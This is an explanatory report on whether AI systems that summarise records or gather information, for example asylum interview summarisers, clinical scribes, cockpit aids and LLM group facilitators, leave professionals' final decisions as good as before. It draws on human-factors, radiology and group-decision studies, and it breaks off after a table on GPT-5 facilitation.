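# AI context-gathering for professional decisions: whether the final decision suffers

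## What it means for an AI system to gather context and a person to decide

An AI system gathers context for a decision when it finds, selects and presents information to a professional, who then makes the decision. For example, when a caseworker rules on an asylum claim, the main evidence is an interview with the claimant. The transcript can run to 50 pages or more, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), which covers a British tool that summarises such transcripts. Suppose the caseworker reads a one-page summary, perhaps checks a passage or two in the transcript, and grants or refuses the claim. The caseworker has made the decision, but most of what they know about the claimant comes from a language model's selection. If that selection omits the sentence that explains an apparent contradiction in the claimant's story, the caseworker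 may never learn that the sentence exists.

Other tools of this kind read hospital records before a doctor sees the patient, interview job applicants, or collect the logs behind a security alert. The argument for all of them is that the machine can do the reading while the person keeps the judgement. Researchers can measure the time saved fairly easily and, with more effort, the accuracy of the prepared material. Neither measurement shows whether the caseworker decides as well from one page as from fifty. Most studies do not test this, which would require a known right answer that asylum claims and many other professional decisions lack.

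### Where gathering ends and deciding begins

The usual terms for dividing such work come from human-factors research, the study of how people operate machines. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four stages of a task that can be automated. In the first, information acquisition, the system collects and registers raw material such as a sensor reading, a search result or an answer to an interview question. In the second, information analysis, it uses that material to assess the situation. The third stage is selecting a decision or action, and the fourth is carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage separately and to a different degree. Context-gathering belongs to the first two. The asylum summary tool does a lot of selecting and analysing information, but the caseworker still decides whether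 to grant or refuse asylum.

The model came with a caution that automation changes human work rather than just replacing parts of it. A caseworker who used to read transcripts now has to judge how far to trust a page the AI system prepared, a different skill that they may never have been taught.

Language models fit fairly easily into older schemes that divide decision-making into phases. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) uses the phases of intelligence, design and choice, which go back to the economist Herbert Simon. It places the models' searching and summarising in the intelligence phase, when the decision-maker is still working out what the problem is.

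In practice, the most important boundary is between the second stage and the third. A recommendation is a proposed answer, such as a diagnosis or a verdict, and it belongs to the third stage even when the person is free to reject it. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), which tries to calculate how much responsibility for an outcome stays with the human, treats systems that only analyse as a distinct type, yet notes that such a system may also recommend an action. Analysis and recommendation are hard to separate in running text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a patient has had chest pain for "maybe a year" and the doctor orders tests to find the cause. The AI-written note records a 12-month history of stable angina, so the next reader finds a diagnosis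 where the history should be.

Some researchers doubt that the four stages predict much. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, agreed with him that models of this type may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems, where outcomes depend on more than human information processing. The stages are still a good way to sort tools. Whether help at one stage is safer than help at another has to be tested, and experimenters have done so with pilots, among others.

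### Condensing and collecting

Context-gathering covers two activities with different limits. An AI system can condense an existing record, as the asylum tool does, or collect information that was not yet in any record, for example by interviewing a patient.

Both usually deal with unstructured data, meaning free text, speech or images with no fixed fields. A program can copy a blood-pressure reading from its labelled field in a database, but someone must judge what matters in a patient's rambling account of a bad month. According to *For the record*, a review of speech tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, a transcript need only be faithful to what people said, but turning it into a clinical record requires judgement about what is relevant and what the writer can safely leave out. When Fox and colleagues had two leading language models grade the importance of the same clinical details,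 their agreement was 0.177 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a written rubric, and a different pair of models and set of details, agreement was 0.662. So the choice of what to keep depends heavily on instructions that the professional reading the result may never see.

Condensing has a ceiling. A summary made only from a record cannot contain more information about the right answer than the record does. Information theory gives this an exact form, the data-processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, X the record, and S a summary produced from X alone. Then

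I(Y; S) ≤ I(Y; X),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality holds for any summariser, however capable. A system can get round it only by bringing in knowledge from outside the record, for instance that two of the listed drugs interact, and at that point it has gone beyond condensing and begun to interpret.

If the summary cannot hold more than the source, any improvement in the decision has to come from what the reader takes in. The inequality describes an ideal reader, but real readers tire, skip and forget. Scott, Hallett and Fettiplace (2013), in *Data-to-text summarisation of patient records*, measured how much readers can miss. They gave 21 clinicians, nine of them final-year medical students, the histories of two cancer patients, one as the original hospital documents and the other as computer-generated summaries.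 They then asked ten factual questions about each, such as when chemotherapy began and where the cancer came back. The clinicians answered 75% correctly from the full records and 80% from the summaries, which was not a statistically significant difference, but the summaries took them about half the time. The study is small, its software long predates language models, and it tested whether clinicians could find facts, not whether they could make a diagnosis. Still, a quarter of the answers from the full records were wrong, even though the clinicians knew what they were looking for and could consult the documents throughout.

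Collecting can go beyond the existing record, since a patient may tell a chatbot about a symptom that nobody had written down. However, its failures are harder to trace. A diligent reader can recover a fact missing from a summary by checking the source record. If an automated interviewer never asks about a medicine, the medicine appears in neither the transcript nor the summary, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the omission.

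### Omission, fabrication and framing

Prepared material can go wrong in several ways, and a reader's chance of noticing differs between them.

An omission is a relevant fact in the source record that is missing from the prepared material. The definition is limited to relevant facts because every summary leaves things out on purpose. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of instructions for patients leaving hospital, counts missing information as an omission only if it was necessary for safe and effective care. Deciding what was necessary takes judgment, so two careful graders can count different numbers of omissions in the same text.

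A fabrication, often called a hallucination, is a statement that the source record does not support. *HALoGEN* (2025), a test of language-model errors, counts such a statement in a summary as hallucinated even when it is factually correct. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an AI summary that changed one word, turning a patient's "moderate" narrowing of the aortic valve into a "severe" one, which could alter treatment. In the same study, ten physicians who commented on AI summaries of patient charts reported missing information more often than hallucinations. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports a similar result from Asgari and colleagues, who had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%.

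Framing is a change of emphasis, order or tone that leaves the facts correct but alters how they read. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four language models summarise product reviews and news interviews, and used a fifth to label each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The label changed in 21.86% of cases. Most changes were to or from neutral, and reversals between positive and negative were rare. In the interviews, some negative passages became neutral and some neutral ones became negative. In 5.94% of cases, the summary resembled the first third of the source markedly more than the middle third. The models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers assumed that a shift in tone would affect readers but did not test this.

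Some errors don't fit neatly into one of these definitions. Fox and colleagues found doctors' hedged remarks recorded as settled diagnoses, a pattern they call hardened uncertainty. The record names the same injury but omits the doctor's doubt. Summaries of conversations can go wrong in other ways. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for grading such summaries, includes missed turns, distorted viewpoints and statements credited to the wrong speaker in its list of errors. In an asylum interview or a medical history, the speaker's identity can matter as much as the statement itself.

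Automation bias is a reader's tendency to accept an automated system's output, or overlook what it omits, without enough checking. Researchers cannot infer it from an uncaught mistake alone. The central example in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* (Subramanian and Rosner, 2025) is a study by Small and colleagues in which junior doctors edited draft accounts of 100 hospital stays, some written by AI and some by clinicians. Fabrications in the AI drafts survived the editing. But the doctors did not know which drafts were AI-written, had never met the patients, and had only ten minutes to review each record and three to edit. Haste and unfamiliarity can explain the result without any special trust in computers, so a hospital that blamed automation bias might spend money on warnings instead of giving its doctors the time they needed.

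### What "without degrading" could mean

In the most direct sense, the final decision does not suffer if it is at least as accurate, meaning that the professional reaches the right answer at least as often as under a baseline. Three baselines are in use.

The first baseline is the professional working alone from the source record, which Scott and colleagues used for factual questions. It is a natural choice where professionals read the whole record. Many do not, so a fair trial would compare the summary with the reading professionals manage on an ordinary working day.

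AI context-gathering can also be compared with a human assistant's, since many professionals already decide from a junior colleague's notes. The evidence for this comparison is mixed and comes mainly from grading the documents. In the study by Small and colleagues, the edited AI drafts did not differ significantly from the clinicians' in overall quality, though they were more complete and contained more fabrications. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, which also covered 100 hospital stays, found comparable quality with more errors in the AI versions, though the likely harm was low. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary-care records, clinicians rated the AI summaries better at avoiding omissions but much worse at leaving out padding, with 91.9% agreeing that the clinician-written summaries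 contained nothing superfluous, against 40.5% for the AI ones. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes against transcripts of the same consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Their standard was strict, and a good note may omit some of what was said, but an AI summary with a few gaps is not obviously worse than what a colleague would have supplied.

The least comfortable baseline is the AI system deciding alone. Suppose a professional is right in 70 cases out of 100 unaided and in 78 with AI-prepared context, while the system would have been right in 85 given the same record. The help improved the professional's decisions, but the system would have done better by itself. Law and accountability may be sufficient reasons to keep the person, but they are separate from accuracy, and evaluators should state which of these reasons they rely on.

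Decisions can also get worse even when just as many of them are right. A caseworker who feels 90% sure should be right about nine times in ten, because they use that confidence to decide whether to ask for a second interview, consult a colleague or sign. A fluent summary that leaves no obvious questions open can raise confidence without raising accuracy. The caseworker can also become less able to notice the system's errors. Someone who skims a file knows roughly which parts they skipped, but has no comparable sense of what a summary left out, even after reading it carefully. They may perform well for months until the system fails on an unusual case.

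### An illustration: when a summary breaks even

This example uses simple arithmetic to show how these quantities interact. The values are invented except where a study is named. The case depends on one detail in a long transcript.

- A reader without AI finds the detail with probability u.
- A summary carries it with probability c, and a reader who sees it there recognises it.
- The reader of the summary also checks the full source with probability v, and then finds the detail with probability u, as before.

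The reader with the summary can succeed by two routes. Either the summary carries the detail, or it does not (probability 1 − c) and the reader checks the source and finds it there (probability vu). The chance of detection is therefore

c + (1 − c)vu.

The summary breaks even when this equals u, the unaided reader's chance. Solving for c gives

c = u(1 − v) / (1 − uv).

Suppose a person reading the sources alone would find a detail 80% of the time. To match that, an AI system's summary must include the detail 80% of the time if the person never checks the sources, and about 67% of the time if they check half the time.

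| Share of cases in which the reader checks the source | Break-even c, hurried reader (u = 0.5) | Break-even c, ordinary reader (u = 0.8) | Break-even c, careful reader (u = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| A quarter | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Half | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Three quarters | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The same summary can therefore help a hurried reader and harm a careful one. Checking occasionally helps little. For the ordinary reader, checking a quarter of cases lowers the required coverage by only five points, and for the careful reader, the required coverage is still 0.83 even after checking three quarters. Checking also uses up the time the summary was meant to save. If the transcript takes an hour to read and the summary five minutes, a reader who checks half the cases averages 35 minutes per case, and one who checks every case takes longer than they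 would without the summary.

The result from Scott and colleagues fits the top row. Their clinicians had no source to check while using the summaries, so v was zero and the summaries needed to match an unaided score of 75%, and they reached 80%. For details that nobody has thought to ask about, u is probably lower than in that experiment, which favours the summary. But a system designed around a known list of questions will probably also include such details less often.

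The argument depends most on the assumption that an omission gives no signal that would prompt a check. Checks help only when the summary lacks the detail, so v is the rate of checking in those cases. If omissions were visible, readers could check rarely and still catch most of them. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) explains that they usually are not visible, because an omitted fact, unlike a fabricated claim, leaves no text to inspect. Language models also have difficulty detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues asked models to score a flawed clinical note against its correct counterpart. Across eight versions of the test, the models ranked the pair correctly 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission (50% is chance).

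Human experts may catch more omissions than assumed. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, about the same share as for plain factual errors. A physician expects certain facts, such as an allergy, and can notice when they are missing. Software can also help detect omissions. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. Their more sensitive version flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound ones. If an ordinary reader checked the source whenever a note was flagged, but never otherwise, the break-even coverage would fall from 0.80 to about 0.72.

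Another assumption probably makes the summary look better than it is. In the formula, a reader who turns to the source after reading the summary is as likely to find the detail as one who started with the source, even though the summary has already suggested what the case is about. In a review study that Fox and colleagues also cite, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. If a check succeeds only half the time, the ordinary reader who checks half the cases needs coverage of 0.73 instead of 0.67, and one who checks every case still needs 0.60.

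The formula leaves out fabrications, which can mislead a reader who would have done well alone, and it assumes that a detail, once found, will be used properly. It also uses a single value for c, although coverage varies with the kind of fact. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, a study of tools that write notes from consultations, found that these tools most often left out psychosocial context, normal findings and symptoms that patients reported themselves. A hospital could measure 95% coverage across all facts while coverage of patients' home circumstances was far lower, and those circumstances may determine whether a patient can safely be discharged.

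## Pilots given information or instructions by automated systems

The belief that it is safer for a system to inform people than to advise them comes largely from experiments with pilots and other operators, most of which predate language models. The experimenters gave groups different kinds of automated help, made the help wrong or missing some of the time, and compared how well each group coped. Flight simulators suit this work because the experimenter controls the weather and the faults, and so knows which decisions were good.

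### Planning a route around a storm

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots a computer tool for changing a flight's route in bad weather. All the pilots could open the same maps of storms, winds and turbulence, and the tool calculated fuel use and arrival time for any route they drew. Ten pilots had only these features. Another ten could also set limits, such as no turbulence, and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The remaining ten had all of these features, and the computer also suggested a route as soon as each case began.

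In one of the four cases, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the software suggested a poor route. The route ran between two severe thunderstorms that could grow and merge, a danger the software ignored because it treated the weather forecast as certain. One of the ten pilots who had to draw their own routes chose it, compared with three of the ten who could ask for a route and four of the ten who saw it at the start. Layton and colleagues wrote that the design had induced 40% of the pilots to select a poor plan, but the data don't support so strong a claim. One pilot in ten chose the route without the suggestion, and the difference between one in ten and four in ten could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.30).

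The researchers also recorded the pilots' spoken reasoning, which is more useful than the count. Nine of the ten who saw the suggestion at the start also worked out a quite different route in detail, more than in either of the other groups, so they were not accepting the computer's answer blindly. Several of them planned a western route but rejected it only because of moderate turbulence in its last third. They then went back to the computer's route without considering how uncertain the forecast around that route was. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

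Another case suggests why drawing a route by hand can help. Eighteen of the 20 pilots with route-finding help took the computer's path around the north of a storm, while six of the ten without it chose a path that kept farther away. Both choices were reasonable. But the pilots drawing their own routes had to zoom in on the map to choose each leg, so they saw how close the shorter path came to the storm and began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others looked at a finished line on a national map and thought it seemed fine. This may be the study's most important observation about context-gathering, because some of a professional's doubts arise only while they are gathering information, and they lose the chance to have those doubts when a system provides the finished product.

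Working by hand also had drawbacks. In a third case, four of the ten pilots without route-finding help went south around a storm and into headwinds, using about 3% more fuel and taking about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had not opened the wind map. Of the 20 pilots with route-finding help, 19 took the better northern route. In the Cheyenne case, one pilot working by hand chose a route that used 24% more fuel than the sensible alternative. Unaided professionals with full access to the record may still miss information in it, as the clinicians searching cancer records did.

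### Status displays and command displays

Layton and colleagues varied how much the computer proposed and when, but did not directly compare giving pilots information with giving them instructions. *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) made that comparison for aircraft icing. Ice on the wings calls for a different response from ice on the tail, which pilots often cannot see. A status display showed pilots where the ice was and left the response to them, while a command display showed them how to respond. Nine pilots flew with each display, and nine flew with no aid.

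*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), a report on the wider project, describes the set-up. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. Eight approaches had ice on the wings, eight had ice on the tail and four had no ice. The aid was right 70% of the time. Pilots without it stalled (the wing or tail lost lift) in 30% of cases. The rate fell to about 18% with accurate information and rose to about 89% with inaccurate information.

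Those percentages combine the two displays. Sarter and Schroeder found that inaccurate information was especially harmful when it came as a command or when the type of icing was unfamiliar. They concluded that status displays may be the better choice unless designers can assume a perfectly reliable aid. They extended this advice to other fields, such as medicine, space flight and process control.

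Human-factors researchers already had an explanation for such a difference. Someone who wants to check a command must reason backwards to the situation that would justify it, whereas someone given a description of the situation can reason forwards and may notice along the way that the description does not fit.

The comparison with no aid at all gets less attention, although it matters more for the question of whether decisions suffer. Inaccurate information left pilots worse off than the unaided group with either display, including the one that only informed. The combined stall rates allow a rough estimate of how reliable the aid had to be. If r is the share of cases in which it is accurate, it breaks even with no aid when

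18.08r + 88.89(1 − r) = 30,

which gives r ≈ 0.83. At the experiment's actual reliability of 70%, the same formula gives a stall rate of about 39%, worse than flying without help. The estimate assumes that the rates hold across all the approaches and that pilots would treat a more reliable aid in the same way. They would probably trust it more, which would make its remaining errors costlier.

Bragg and colleagues suggested that a command display may be preferable when a pilot must act at once, as in a stall, even if the command is sometimes wrong. They favoured the status display when there is time to think, or when a wrong action would have very serious consequences. Most desk work allows time to think, since a caseworker or a doctor reading a file rarely has to respond within seconds.

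Showing pilots how confident an aid is can also help. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots fly 28 approaches each with an icing aid. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half also saw a continually updated estimate of its confidence, and they had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. This second result depends on the aircraft reacting while there is still time to change course, and few professional decisions provide feedback that early.

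### Combining eighteen experiments

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree was higher if a system did more of the work within a stage, or reached a later one of the four stages that run from acquiring information to carrying out an action. They expected more automation to improve results while it worked and worsen them when it failed. They called this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall.

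The experiments measured different things, and few reported effect sizes, so the researchers worked with ranks. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, with unaided work at zero, and then by outcome, treating two conditions as tied unless the original experiment had found a statistically significant difference between them. For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1, and averaged the results. The method shows whether an outcome tends to rise or fall with automation but not by how much, because a large difference counts the same as a barely significant one.

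| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is happening in the system they are controlling. The evidence that it declines is mixed. Five experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement. The average effect was only just statistically significant on a one-tailed test, which is more lenient than the usual two-tailed test.

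The most important finding for context-gathering came from six experiments in which automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. This shift correlated with better performance during normal operation (+0.68) and worse performance after a breakdown (−0.90). Onnasch and colleagues called it a critical boundary. Their explanation was that people who still choose the action themselves keep a better understanding of the situation, which helps when they have to take over.

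The −0.90 is much less solid than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Their correlations were −0.82 and −1, and Manzey and Onnasch helped run both experiments. The boundary may be real, but two related experiments are weak evidence for a rule about medicine or asylum law. The researchers also concluded that each increase in automation seems to add some risk, even below the boundary.

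The result is further limited because "breakdown" meant that the automation stopped and people had to do the task by hand. The icing experiment by Sarter and Schroeder was one of the six, but it contributed only to the figure for normal operation because its pilots never lost the aid altogether. They received wrong information from an aid that appeared to be working. For a caseworker, the equivalent of a breakdown is the summary tool going offline, in which case they would know that they had to read the transcript.

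### Experts and later tests

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack predictions with expert operators doing realistic control tasks in a full-scale simulator, and did not find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had not tested the effect properly. The meta-analysis team accepted that their evidence lacked real operators in complex settings, and said that few such data existed when they did the work.

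Part of the dispute is statistical. A study may detect no difference because none exists or because it had too few operators, and expert operators are hard to recruit in large numbers. The rest is about whether results from simple laboratory tasks apply to complex systems at all. Jamieson and Skraaning hold that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so no number of results from simple tasks will let a designer deduce how people will perform in a complex one. They would build design principles from observations in the complex setting itself. If they are right, the pilot experiments offer little more than ideas to test in hospitals and government offices.

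The effect has continued to appear in the laboratory. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students directed simulated air traffic. For half, the system highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether the two would come too close. For the other half, the system found the conflicts and resolved them by sending one aircraft higher. Both systems missed the same six of 30 conflicts. Students who had worked with the highlighting resolved the missed conflicts faster than the other students did.

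The highlighting tool resembles context-gathering more closely than an icing display does. It picks out what deserves attention, and when it fails, it leaves something out without warning. It also marked near misses as well as true conflicts, so students had to judge every pair and stayed in practice. However, the other system acted on its own, so we can't tell from the result how students would have done with one that recommended a change of altitude and waited for approval.

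### From cockpit displays to written summaries

These experiments support a limited inference about tools that produce text. If two tools prepare a case equally well but only one adds a recommendation, the one without it will probably do less damage when it is wrong. The experiments give much weaker support to the claim usually drawn from this, that a tool which only informs leaves the decision as good as it was before. The icing study is evidence against that claim, since wrong information alone was worse than no aid.

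A status display also contains very little information. The icing display reported where the ice was, and a pilot could read it at a glance. When it was wrong, it showed a specific claim that other evidence could contradict. A summary of a 50-page interview makes dozens of statements and omits hundreds. A wrong statement in the summary is comparable to a wrong icing display, but the cockpit experiment had nothing comparable to an omission.

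Pilots also had other evidence, because they could feel the aircraft shake and watch the airspeed fall. In the study by McGuirl and Sarter, some changed their response when the first one failed. Pilots with inaccurate information still stalled in almost nine cases out of ten. A caseworker reading a summary has no such signals unless they open the transcript, and if they wrongly refuse a claim, they may not find out for months, if ever. People probably wouldn't resist errors better under those conditions than pilots did in the simulator.

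The tests that came closest to omission still let participants see the source information. In the study by Griffiths and colleagues, the aircraft that the system failed to highlight were on the same map as those it highlighted. In the study by Layton and colleagues, nothing on the screen marked the forecast as uncertain, but pilots knew from experience that storms move unpredictably, and those who looked closely at the map applied that knowledge. A caseworker who reads only the summary cannot see the source information and cannot work out from experience what a particular claimant said.

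Even in the cockpit, status and command were not fully distinct. The icing display reported a diagnosis, ice on the tail, and a trained pilot who believes that diagnosis has little left to decide. Similarly, a summary stating that a claimant gave inconsistent accounts of an arrest recommends nothing, but a caseworker who accepts it has nearly decided to disbelieve the claimant. If the summary instead quoted the two passages side by side, the caseworker could judge whether they conflict. How much a text tool leaves its user to decide may therefore depend less on whether it gives a verdict than on whether it presents the evidence or a conclusion drawn from it. Experiments with fact-checkers can test this difference more directly than cockpit experiments can.

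## How radiologists and discussion groups use the information they are given

When a tool presents evidence and leaves the conclusion to its user, the user has to combine that evidence with what they already know. People can do this badly even when the evidence is accurate. Some of the most careful measurements of this problem come from radiology, where researchers can show a doctor an X-ray with or without extra information and compare the diagnoses.

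### X-rays with clinical history, AI predictions or both

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) varied the information professional radiologists had when they read a chest X-ray. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI system's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI system used only the X-ray to predict the probability that the patient had particular conditions. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Chatbots now collect some of this information by interviewing patients.

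In their August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues analyse the work of 227 radiologists on 324 past cases from Stanford. Of these radiologists, 159 read 60 cases each, 15 in each of four conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 cases in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The remaining 35 read 50 cases first without the AI predictions and then with them. Many lung conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer.

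The history brought the radiologists' probability estimates 4.0% closer to the experts' answer. This gain was small, less than one percentage point of an average gap of about 22. The AI predictions produced no significant improvement on average, although the system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists had not ignored the system, as their estimates moved about 18% closer to its predictions when they could see them. Readings also took about 4% longer with the predictions.

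The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of the history. The five experts had read it before giving their opinions, so a radiologist who also read it might have moved towards their answer just because they had the same information. The results held when Agarwal and colleagues replaced the experts' answer with the average opinion of the other participants, which partly addresses this concern.

The AI predictions also helped in some cases and hurt in others, though their average effect was flat. Radiologists improved when the system gave a condition a very low probability, and got worse when it gave a middling one. They benefited when they had been unsure, but did worse when they had been confident, usually correctly, that nothing was wrong.

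### Counting the same evidence twice

More information should never worsen the average decision of a perfect reasoner, who could ignore an unhelpful prediction. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for an error in how the radiologists combined the system's prediction with their own reading. The best explanation they found was that radiologists treated the two as independent, although both came from the same image.

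Suppose a patient is as likely to have a disease as not, and the radiologist sees a shadow that favours disease 4 to 1. The probability of disease is now 80%. An AI system then reports a result that also favours disease 4 to 1. If the two signals are independent, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, which is a probability of 94%. If the AI result is based only on the same shadow, it adds no information and the probability is still 80%. A radiologist who believes the 94% figure in that case expects to be wrong about once in 17 such cases, but will be wrong once in five.

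The radiologists in the experiment made a second error that partly hid the first. Agarwal and colleagues described their estimates with the equation

log(final odds) = b × log(AI evidence) + d × log(own odds),

where the AI evidence is a likelihood ratio, such as the 4 to 1 in the example. A perfect reasoner would have b and d equal to 1, and would count as AI evidence only what the prediction added to their own reading. In the version that fitted best, the radiologists ignored the overlap, with b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. They gave the system far too little weight. With those values, the radiologist in the example ends up at 83%, close to the right answer if the system repeats the shadow and well short of it if the evidence is new.

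The harm came when the radiologists moved their estimates in the wrong direction, since underweighting alone would only have wasted some of the system's help. For example, if 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist who notices a shadow might put the probability at 60% while the system puts it at 30%. Because 30% is three times the usual rate, it looks like further evidence of disease, and the fitted equation raises the radiologist's estimate to 67%. But the system's lower estimate is based on the same shadow, so if the system is generally accurate, the radiologist has reason to lower the estimate. The radiologists' average estimates did rise when the system gave a probability between 20% and 60%, whereas the researchers' model of a perfect reasoner predicts a fall.

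Agarwal and colleagues then sorted the readings by what ignoring the overlap would do to each:

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in gap from the experts' answer when AI was shown |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, by no more than it should | 25.1% | 9.5 points smaller |
| Moves the right way, but perhaps too far | 52.4% | 3.2 points larger |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | 4.2 points larger |

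Weighted by their shares, these changes almost exactly cancel, which explains the flat average. The equation rests on assumptions, notably that a radiologist's stated probabilities capture everything they took from the image. The finding that middling predictions made radiologists worse does not depend on the equation. The error is also hard to explain by ignorance of the system, because the researchers had told the radiologists that it used only the X-ray and had shown them 50 examples of its output.

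A caseworker could make the same mistake with a summary. Suppose the caseworker reads in the summary that an asylum claimant gave two different dates for an arrest, then skims the transcript, finds both dates and feels that a second source has confirmed the problem. The skim shows that the discrepancy is really in the transcript, but it adds no new evidence about whether the claimant is lying. If the discrepancy favours disbelief 4 to 1, the caseworker should still be at 80%, and moving to 94% would count the same pair of statements twice.

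Someone who has taken in the whole record learns nothing more about the right answer from a summary made from that record alone, as the data-processing inequality implies. A reader who has only skimmed the record can learn something, because the summary may cover passages they missed. But the summary probably also influenced where they looked, so finding nothing to contradict it is weak reassurance. Agreement between two colleagues who read the same summary is also weak reassurance, because it partly reflects one selection of facts. A country expert's report or a medical examination would be much better evidence, because it could contradict the transcript.

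The clinical history helped radiologists partly because it contained facts that were not visible in the X-ray. This suggests that AI context-gathering is more useful when it adds information the professional would otherwise lack than when it restates what they are about to read. However, the radiologists received the original history. If an AI system had prepared it and left out a persistent cough, they could not have learned about the cough from the image. Extra material can also make people more confident without making them more accurate, as a study of horse-race handicappers found.

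### Groups that share more facts

A committee has to get its members to say what they know before it can combine the evidence as a person deciding alone would. Psychologists study this with the hidden-profile task, in which each member of a group receives some of the facts about several options. All the facts together favour one option, but most members' own facts favour a different one. Groups usually do badly because they spend their time discussing facts that everyone already has. A language model can help by gathering context from people instead of documents, asking quiet members to contribute and keeping track of what people have said.

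In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three invented cities for a sporting event. Eldoron scored 6 and Myloria 2 on the full set of ten facts per city, with each good fact counting as +1 and each bad one as −1. But the researchers distributed the facts so that every member's own set favoured Myloria. The groups were split about equally between having no help, seeing a message that encouraged them to share what they knew, having a sixth participant as facilitator, and having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as facilitator. Neither facilitator had any facts about the cities. GPT-4o posted to the chat every 90 seconds during the ten-minute discussion, summarising points and asking named members to speak.

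Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of the groups without help. But only 23% of the GPT-4o groups chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of those without help, 30% of those with a human facilitator and 21% of those with the message. These differences could be due to chance.

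The researchers also added up the facts mentioned in each group to work out which city those facts favoured. It was Eldoron in 63% of the groups with GPT-4o and 60% of those without help. So the extra facts hardly changed which city had the better case, and many groups rejected the city that their own discussion favoured. Facts about Myloria, which everyone had initially preferred, were more strongly associated with the final choice than facts about Eldoron. The scoring treats every fact as equally important, and a group that cared most about the weather could reasonably disagree with it. Even so, Myloria's advantage looks like an effect of first impressions. A professional who forms a view from the opening lines of a summary could be similarly influenced when reading the rest.

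A second experiment, reported in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), had a better result. In it, 138 groups of three chose the best of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate had ten ratings. All three members saw four of them, and each member also saw two that the others did not. The researchers told participants that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. GPT-5 followed the chat and decided when to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue against an emerging consensus. It wrote to each member privately in one version and to the whole group in the other. It was not told which candidate was best.

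| | No facilitator | Private messages | Messages to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privately held ratings of the best candidate that members shared, of six | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Groups in which at least two members had seen enough to identify the best candidate | 18 of 46 | 13 of 46 | 23 of 46 |
| Correct choices among those groups | 9 (50%) | 11 (85%) | 16 (70%) |
| Correct choices among all groups | 15 (33%) | 26 (57%) | 26 (57%) |

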